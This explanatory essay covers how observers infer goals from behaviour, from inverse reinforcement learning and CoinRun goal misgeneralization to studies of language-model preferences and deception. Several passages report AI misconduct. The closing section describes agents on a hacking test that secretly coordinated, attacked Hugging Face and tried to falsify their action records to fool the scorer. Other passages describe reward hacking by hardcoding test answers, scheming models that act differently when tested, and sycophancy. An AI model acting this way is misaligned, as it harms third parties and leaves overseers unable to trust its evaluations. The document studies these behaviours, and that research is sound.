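| How Tom plans | Reward for the step towards A | Reward for the other step | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the step with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Steps towards A |
| Takes the step with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Steps towards A |
| Steps towards A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Steps towards A |

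In the first account Tom is rational. In the second he is anti-rational and wants the opposite of what he gets. In the third he is indifferent and wants nothing. We can construct all three accounts for any policy, however complicated. For the rational account, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the anti-rational account. Dropping the reward and building the policy into the planner gives the indifferent one.

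Watching Tom for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what Tom would do in every possible situation. This ambiguity is worse than the one about a perfectly rational agent's rewards, which an observer can reduce by seeing the agent in more environments. Interventions don't solve the problem either. Bob put his matches away when the insurer promised to pay regardless, but a Bob who hated money and always chose what was worst for him would have done the same. Ward and colleagues could connect intention with behaviour because they assumed that the agent chooses the best policy.

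We can't rely on simplicity to rule out the odd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any account of Tom has to contain enough information to generate his policy, and each of the three adds only a line or two to that, so in any reasonable programming language all three are close to the shortest possible. A sensible account of a real person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify all her biases, including why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both halves of the sensible account gives another that is about as simple, so simplicity can't tell us whether she wants something or its opposite.

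A natural objection is that nobody thinks Tom hates coffee and fetches it by mistake every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. They also conclude that people can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

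The corridor example shows how much such an assumption contributes. A positive β means that Tom tends to do what gets him closer to his end. If β were −1, he would tend to do the reverse. If he wanted the printer, he would then step towards the coffee with probability 0.88. If the observer considers β = 1 and β = −1 equally probable, her belief that he wants coffee stays at 0.5 however far he walks. If she thinks that one person in a thousand has β = −1, it can rise no higher than 0.999. Ordinary assumptions about competence therefore narrow down the possible ends a great deal, but the observer doesn't get those assumptions from watching Tom walk.

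Evolution doesn't by itself justify assumptions about how wants lead to actions, because creatures who always did the opposite of what they wanted would not necessarily have died out. A man who wanted to starve and planned backwards, for example, would eat three meals a day. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more careful evolutionary argument, that many biases made good use of limited mental resources in the environments where people evolved. They object that working this out in practice looks extremely difficult, and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution favors.

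Looking at how an agent reaches its decisions is more promising. In one example, a poker player has a strong hand, but her opponent is playing with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win and be relying on his confidence. We could tell these explanations apart if we could see which information she used and interpret what we saw. We could also watch what she does when she knows his cards. That test still assumes she can tell a winning hand from a losing one, but few people would object to that assumption.

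The assumption is less secure in hard cases. Everyone can agree that Joan isn't trying to get unfit and failing, but ordinary ideas of competence don't settle whether her mistake is signing the gym contract or staying home in the evenings. People also disagree about what is rational, as Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found when they gave subjects a well-known puzzle about lotteries. Some subjects changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer has even less reason to trust her assumptions about an unfamiliar kind of agent, such as a computer program, because she formed them by living among people.

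### Testing the answer

**The observer can add a "no end" hypothesis.** Tom may be pacing while he talks on the phone, in which case each step is equally likely to go left or right. Suppose the observer gives coffee, the printer and pacing a probability of one third each. If Tom goes left, right, left, right, the likelihood is 0.88² × 0.12², or about 0.011, for both coffee and the printer, and 0.5⁴, or about 0.063, for pacing. The probability she gives to pacing then rises to 0.74. Without that hypothesis, she would have divided her belief equally between coffee and the printer and waited for him to choose. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for deciding whether a moving shape is pursuing anything.

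An observer should check how much her conclusion depends on the noise parameter, β. If she knows that Tom gave up coffee and sees him take two steps towards it, the probability she gives to coffee being his goal is 0.42 with β at 0.5, 0.85 with β at 1, and above 0.99 with β at 2. When her conclusion depends this much on β, she should estimate β from occasions when she knew where he was going. The values that best fitted people's judgements in the three maze experiments ranged from 0.5 to 5, so a value that suits one setting may not suit another.

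**She can test her belief by predicting an action she hasn't seen.** Another step to the left would be a poor test, because a man who always turns left would take it too. She could swap the coffee machine and the printer, as Woodward did with the toys, and make sure Tom knows. If she started with equal priors and has seen him take two steps to the left, she believes with probability 0.98 that he wants coffee. The next time he stands in the middle of the corridor, she should expect him to go right with probability 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.12, or about 0.87. If he goes left, he may want the printer this time, or he may have turned left out of habit.

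## What a reward signal says about an agent's goal

An observer has to infer what Tom finds rewarding from his steps in the corridor. The designer of a program that learns by reinforcement knows more, because she chose the reward signal, the number that the program receives after its actions and that training uses to change its policy. But it is risky to infer the program's goal directly from that number, because people use "the reward" for three different things.

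In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The table compares the three things for a program trained to play it.

| What "the reward" can mean | In CoinRun | Closest notion | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer hopes for | A program that collects coins | An adopted end | The end is the designer's, and the program may never come to share it |
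| The number used in training | 10 for touching the coin, 0 for everything else | A desire, since it favours some outcomes | It is part of the training procedure, and the program need not be drawn to anything |
| What the trained program pursues | Whatever it heads for | A revealed want | It could also be an adopted end, if the program settles on it and plans for it |

### Two signals for one route

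Suppose an agent starts at s0 in a corridor with three places, s0, s1 and s2. It can step forward, step back or wait. Reaching s2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The discount is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If the agent steps forward twice, the reward is 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, so the route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Designers often add extra rewards along the way to make learning faster. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of doing this called potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

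R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

R₁ is the old reward for taking action a in place s and arriving at s′, and R₂ is the new one. γ is the discount factor, and Φ is the potential, a number the designer assigns to each place. Suppose she gives s0, s1 and s2 potentials of 0, 5 and 0.

| Move | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| s1 to s2 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
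| Waiting at s1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| s1 back to s0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

Under the new rewards, the route from s0 to s2 is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, and going from s0 to s1 and back is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. An agent at s1 loses 4 by going on to s2, but it would lose 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 by waiting there forever, so going on is still better by 1. Yet anyone who saw only the new rewards would think that the designer wanted the agent at s1 and was punishing it for reaching s2.

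Skalse and Abate prove that two signals rank all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. The changes are shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. For example, if a jump succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for each success is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for each attempt. An observer therefore has to compare whole policies to learn what a signal favours, because a single reward is compatible with almost any ranking of them.

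### Working back from conduct to reward

In 2000 Ng and Russell asked which rewards would make a given agent's policy the best one in its surroundings. Inferring rewards this way is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it is closely related to revealed preference. Some engineers use it only to make a machine copy an expert. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred reward then doesn't have to match what the expert was after. It does have to match if the purpose is to understand the expert.

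Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's main theorem. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place under the policy, and P_a contains the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each place to an agent that follows the policy. So the theorem requires that, from every place, the policy's action leads to a next place that is on average at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to.

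Suppose an agent always walks to s2 and stays there, in a version of the corridor where the game never ends and each moment's reward depends on where the agent is. With a discount of 0.9, the theorem reduces to two conditions: R(s2) ≥ R(s1), and 0.1 × R(s1) + 0.9 × R(s2) ≥ R(s0). Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for s0, s1 and s2 satisfy both. So do 0.5, 0 and 1, which would mean the agent was giving up something it liked at s0. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also work, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason not to walk to s2.

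Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's reward. They consider the first superficial, and no experiment can remove it. For example, no experiment can show whether four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because these are the same preferences on different scales. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent cares about nothing. The second kind arises because a single environment may not give the agent the choices that would distinguish one reward from another. Experiments can remove this kind by changing the environment. If somebody blocks the way to s2, the agent has to choose between s0 and s1, and its choice shows which it values more.

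In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value a square y that some of those paths cross. Moving the walls shows that it also values y. In another maze, it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

An experimenter who can connect the places freely could find all the rewards, up to the choice of units. She first finds the best and worst places by having the agent choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For each remaining place, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. The odds at which the agent is indifferent show how good that place is. Each experiment can test many places at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

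This reveals more than an observer could learn from watching a single routine, but it assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its rewards depend on places rather than moves, which excludes signals like the shaped one above. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that such assumptions hold for agents built on language models. They had one such agent, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way across a grid to a goal. One version of the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of its attempts but picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would have to conclude that the agent valued keys, but it might only have been making a mistake, since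 keys matter in most games that contain them.

### When the observer has the wrong model

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who assumes nothing about how an agent plans can't infer what it wants. In practice, researchers assume that the agent chooses optimally, or nearly optimally with some randomness. This assumption is always at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how much harm a slight error can do.

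They measure the distance between the true reward and the inferred one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every policy the same way. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the agent's discount or about where each action leads, she has no guarantee that the distance will be less than 0.5, which they describe as very large.

The corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's discount is 0.9 but the observer thinks it is 0.89. She sees it walk to s2, where the game ends, and infers these rewards: −17.8 for stepping from s0 to s1, 2.2 for each step spent waiting at s1, and 21 for going from s1 to s2. These rewards come from shaping the original signal with a potential of −20 at s1. At a discount of 0.89, waiting at s1 forever is worth 2.2 / 0.11 = 20, which is less than 21, so the rewards explain why the agent goes on. At the real discount, waiting is worth 2.2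 / 0.1 = 22, so if she trained a machine with that discount on the inferred rewards, its best policy would be to stop at s1.

A sensible observer wouldn't choose those numbers when a reward of 1 for reaching s2 fits just as well. Skalse and Abate prove theorems about what she can guarantee, and they accept that excluding strange rewards might help, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors but better models reduced them. The way people discount delayed rewards is still a difficulty. Most methods assume that each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same fraction, but someone may prefer £10 today to £11 tomorrow and also prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30.

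Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and can choose rewards of any size. She can then be wrong about β, which controls how random the agent's choices are, and still infer rewards that rank every policy correctly, because doubling β only halves the rewards she infers. In Tom's case, her conclusion depended a great deal on β because she had seen him take only two steps and had fixed the penalty for each in advance.

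### The coin at the end of the level

In experiments with the video game CoinRun, the researchers knew the reward exactly, but the program still learned to pursue something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained program reached the coin reliably.

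They then put the coin in random places. The program still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same moves and so earned the same reward. Moving the coin, an intervention in Ward and colleagues' sense, made the two goals require different moves.

A program that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so a count of coins can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily explain the difference of 3.63 points. It also didn't seek out the coin after passing it.

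Langosco and colleagues also wanted to know whether the program was heading for the wall or just to the right, so they made the end wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. Training had also produced a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and whether there was a coin in the picture made no discernible difference. The program's moves therefore didn't match the critic's estimates, and neither tracked the coin.

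"Going right" is best understood as the program's revealed want. The network had no memory and received one picture at a time, so it chose each move from what was on the screen and could not follow a plan it had made earlier. A rule that favours moving right in nearly every picture would be enough to make it look determined to reach the end of the level.

In another game, training rewarded the program for opening chests, which requires keys, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the program went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. This resembles a man who keeps hoarding money after he has bought his house, except that the man once wanted a house, and the program may only ever have pursued chests as something to visit between keys.

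More varied training changed what the programs pursued. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past it, and a higher percentage reduced it further. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. But in a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the program stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

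Varied training helps only with the differences that somebody has thought to vary. In another maze experiment, the reward in training was a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When the program was then offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 mazes that gave it a clear choice.

### Whether a reward can express any goal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. The goal has to rank possible courses of events, and the ranking has to meet five conditions:

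- It compares any two courses of events.
- If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- Putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, and never reverses it.

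The first four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory. The fifth lets the designer add up rewards step by step. If V is the value of a future, r the reward for the step and γ the discount, then V(step, then future) = r + γ · V(future).

A man who wants his socks to match, but doesn't mind whether they are red or blue, breaks the fifth condition, because he prefers red after a red sock and blue after a blue one. Suppose a signal scores each sock only by its colour and the foot it goes on, and the two matching pairs tie for the highest total. The two mixed pairs use the same four scores, so their average total is the same, and at least one of them must score as high as a matching pair. The designer can avoid this by letting the second sock's score depend on the first. Many apparent exceptions to the hypothesis can be removed by describing the choice more fully in this way, but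 as with the guest who left the last apple, we need some independent reason for the fuller description.

The reward hypothesis is about what goals a designer can express through reward. CoinRun's reward signal expressed the designer's goal, since only reaching the coin gave reward, but training still produced a program that ran past the coin.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Alex Turner's essay of 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect an agent to pursue reward just because reward trained it. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly. In the simplest of them, the change after each action is

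change in the network's settings = learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(a | s)

The gradient is the direction to adjust the settings to make the action just taken more probable. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, and has one adjustable score for each. It goes left and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the score for left rises by 0.5 and the score for right falls by 0.5, so the probability of going left next time becomes e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. The reward has made going left more likely without giving the agent any idea of reward or desire for it. In CoinRun, the same calculation made moving right more likely.

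Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and, when it has to choose between reward and finishing its task, reliably chooses reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would choose reward and no pizza over pizza and no reward. The test is useful because it separates reward from finishing the task, which come together in ordinary training. The CoinRun program wouldn't pass, but it had little way to learn that a coin in the middle of a level would bring reward. The test is fair only if the agent understands which option brings the reward.

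The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The objection is strongest for a program that learns to predict rewards, simulates several plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted total. Such a program aims at reward in a fairly literal sense, but it aims at the reward it predicts, which may differ from the reward it receives. For example, a program that planned using the CoinRun critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall.

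One reason for doubting that agents will pursue reward is weaker for language models. The CoinRun network had no concept of reward when its training began, so training had no thoughts about reward to reinforce. A language model has already read a great deal about reward, and about machines that seek it, before its reinforcement training begins. If it sometimes chooses actions because it expects them to score well, and they do, training can make it do so more often.

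Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model is a way of comparing such possibilities. It treats training as a process that selects among patterns of thinking, and predicts that the patterns most likely to guide a system in use are those whose actions during training helped them to be selected. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well:

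- A fitness-seeker pursues for its own sake either influence over how the system behaves in use or something that leads to it, such as reward.
- A schemer pursues the same influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user.

All three could cheat in the same way. If a program has to pass a set of tests, for example, each might write the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. The follow-up post notes that AI systems often exploit their rewards, and that people often don't distinguish this behaviour from its possible motives. Seeing a system cheat on its tests is therefore weak evidence that it wants reward. The reward-seeking kind of fitness-seeker would pursue reward as an end, the schemer would pursue it as a means, and the kludge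 might not pursue it at all.

The model is a framework for making predictions, and the post includes no experiment showing which kind of pattern current systems contain. The post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them, which could matter most. Motives may also keep changing once a system is in use, especially if it has a lasting memory and communicates with other copies of itself.

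An experimenter could still look for differences by giving a system Turner's choice in several settings. She would tell it which option earns the reward and which completes the task, and vary whether its choice could affect later training. A system that wants reward for its own sake should choose the reward either way. A schemer has a reason to choose it only when it believes that the choice will affect what it becomes or how people use it. A kludge's choice should depend more on how closely the task resembles its training, so she should include some tasks that look nothing like that training. It would be hard to convince the system that a choice won't count, and a schemer that suspected a test would choose whatever it thought she wanted to see.

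## How language models' statements, choices and conduct compare

A language model learns to continue text from human writing, and further training usually turns it into a helpful assistant. If someone asks it whether it would rather write metaphors or convert temperatures, it will answer fluently. When Joan says she wants to get fit, her remark is evidence that she does, partly because we know roughly how people come to say such things. A model was trained on many remarks like hers, so it could produce one whether or not it was disposed to act on it.

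A model's choices are hard to interpret too, because they can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. An instruction can also give the model an end for a single task, as when Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". The model may not keep that end after the conversation is over.

### Choosing a task and having to do it

Researchers can study models' preferences without relying on what the models say about themselves by making them do what they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Each model picked one of two options on the first line of its reply and then started work on it.

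In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of the tedious ones. A preference for writing less can't explain this difference alone, because it would have led the models to choose the shorter version of every task. The difference tended to be bigger in more capable models.

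In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers also used a language model to write questions that called for the kind of writing the models mostly produced when they could write about anything, which was contemplative essays on subjects like memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others. Requests for ethical judgments or product recommendations were unpopular with all 20 models. A model typically chose a question from its favourite category over one from its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time.

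Calling these questions "leisure" may be too generous. A language model wrote them, while people wrote the rest, and the models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have chosen these partly for the prose. The models may also favour the kind of text they produce most readily, which they could do without enjoying it.

The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Having such an answer lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A model therefore had a 1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)), or about 14 per cent, chance of choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one with a less unwelcome answer. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", which implies that the models were trying to please the asker. They might instead have been avoiding questions that are hard to answer tactfully. Researchers could help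 distinguish these explanations by telling the models that the asker will never see the answer and checking whether they still avoid the question.

The third experiment used 180 tasks from various occupations. The models preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and real estate came last. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply at 300 tokens (a couple of paragraphs), so the models began these tasks but didn't complete them. The models didn't know about the limit when they chose among tasks.

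Economists often make people's choices binding, because this gives them a reason to choose what they really prefer. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models by requiring them to do the tasks they choose. But this gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it cares which task it does, which is part of what the experiment is meant to find out. The requirement does at least show that a model's choice determines which task it does.

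The order of the options also strongly influenced some models' choices. In the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models would have chosen the option in their favoured position at least 76 per cent of the time if the questions had been equally attractive. The researchers randomised the order and corrected the rankings for this bias. They found that more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, this trend weakened for the questions and was no longer clear for the occupational tasks.

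These results concern revealed wants. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences. The experiments didn't test whether anything appealed to the models, although words like "leisure" and "aversion" suggest desires. They also didn't test for adopted ends. For that, we would want to know whether a model that had to sort 160 words would look for a way to avoid the task. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the preferences emerged without anyone training for them, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the models before their final training.

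### How the question changes the answer

If models' choices depend this much on how a question is worded, the wording may also account for part of any gap between what they say and what they choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values mattered more, using a list of 16 that included privacy and truthfulness. For what they call revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas and worked out which values the chosen actions favoured.

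This produced two rankings of the values for each model, which the researchers compared using Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| When asked about values | When given dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose one | Must choose one | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
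| May answer "equal preference" or "depends" | Must choose one | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal preference" or "depends" | May answer "equal preference" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first row alone suggests that Llama's choices have little to do with the values it professes, whereas the second suggests that it is fairly consistent. The results probably differ because a model with no settled view about privacy and creativity still has to pick one when it can't give a neutral answer, and the researchers then count its pick as a preference. When they allowed neutral answers about values, models gave them between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. The figure of 0.7 therefore describes only the comparisons on which Llama volunteered a view.

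The low correlations in the last row don't show that the models ignore their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models' answers were almost all neutral. If a model answered "depends" to 2,900 of the 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values would be based on only the other 100. "Depends" may also be the best answer, since most people would struggle to say whether privacy matters more than truthfulness without knowing whose privacy was at stake.

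Adding a model's own stated ranking to its instructions rarely brought its choices in the dilemmas closer to that ranking and often moved them further away.

Wang and colleagues would probably not count these choices as revealed preferences. They criticise an earlier trolley-problem study because the models were only responding to hypothetical cases, as they are here. Mahajan and colleagues compare two kinds of statement, one about values in general and one about what to do in a particular story. Their results are a good reason to distrust any single measure of the gap, but they are weak evidence of revealed wants and don't bear on desires or adopted ends. A more informative test would give a model a real task that it could finish sooner by disclosing something private.

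### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model while it pursues a goal. When an agent steps away from its goal, an observer can't tell from the step alone whether the agent has stopped pursuing the goal or is mistaken about where it is. Arghal and colleagues, whose agent was distracted by a useless key, tried to find out by examining the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text.

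They first checked how it behaved. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no clear difference to its performance, so it wasn't just heading in one preset direction like the CoinRun program. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the activations what was in each square of the grid. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were usually close, with an average error of less than two squares even on the largest grids. This gave the researchers a rough map of the grid as the agent represented it.

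On average, 58 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were among the best moves on the decoded map. Many of its mistakes may therefore have been sensible moves based on a wrong map, like the student's walk to look for a food truck that wasn't there. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5, so the map must have missed some of what the agent was using.

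Another probe was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves from a single set of activations. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it was worse at predicting the next move but slightly better at predicting longer sequences. It got the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about the agent's future moves, as we would expect if it had at least a rough plan.

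It is less clear whether the agent used this information. The researchers replaced some activations with others from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The replacement affected the agent's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. Hommel had a similar worry about brain activity in people.

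Arghal and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to adopted ends than a list of choices is, because it concerns plans and beliefs about how to carry them out. But the prompt supplied the end, and nobody tested whether the agent would stick to it when a better option appeared. The experiment also doesn't show whether reaching the goal appealed to the agent, or whether other models work the same way.

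### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Arghal and colleagues knew which goal they had given their agent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider cases where an observer doesn't know the agent's goal. To test deception detectors, they wanted clear examples of models trying to deceive someone, but they concluded that researchers don't yet have them.

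Their argument starts from the idea that if we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often make a good guess at the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat or escape, so its actions are evidence of what it believes. But we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and several combinations may fit the same behaviour. Observers of the hungry student also had to infer both his beliefs and his goals, but they could assume that he wanted lunch and had only three kinds to choose from.

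In one honesty test, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent and the only one who knows about a security breach at its facility. The president then asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro says they are, which counts as a lie in the test. But its reply also describes the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short story might. Gemini may have been trying to deceive someone it believed was the president, writing a scene it thought the user wanted, or following what it took to be an instruction to keep the breach secret. When Smith and colleagues asked several models about prompts from this test, the models rated them as implausible, though the question itself may have made them suspicious.

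Prompts are an unreliable way to test whether changing a model's beliefs changes its answers, because models can treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

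Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers always need assumptions that behaviour can't supply to infer what an agent wants. We have many such assumptions about people that hardly anyone disputes, but researchers still disagree about what drives a language model, if anything does. Smith and colleagues say that attributing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult at best and may be underdetermined at worst, though they don't claim that it is hopeless.

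We can observe when a person acts against what he says he believes. In a conversation, though, everything a model does is also something it says, so if it contradicts itself, we have no obvious way to tell which statement reflects its belief. One way to address this is to study models that do more than talk. An agent that edits files and runs programs can act in ways that conflict with its statements. It also has a limited budget, so we can see what it gives up to get one result rather than another.

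Smith and colleagues are cautious about this reply because behaviour outside a simple test usually has more possible explanations. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, agents that appear to follow a strategy could be repeating something that worked in training.

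### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent had to break into a given program through a given weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, although an obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers.

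This makes sense only given what the agents believed. Many had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag by another route. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the scoring worked would have expected them to hand in their flags and stop.

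METR's investigators, two from its staff and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To study why agents joined the attack, the investigators used AI agents to analyse transcripts from 100 agents that joined during the hour when recruitment peaked. Most of the 100 appeared to have more than one reason.

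| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

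The AI analysts judged that about 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts in order to see how the scorer had judged them.

The agents' written reasoning is a kind of statement, but they produced it while working, not in answer to a question about their motives. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions, yet they showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to see it. This makes it less likely that they wrote it for show. Smith and colleagues point out, though, that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour, so it matters that the agents' actions fit the same explanation. Before the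 attack, they put most of their joint effort into ways of making their flags look legitimate to the scorer.

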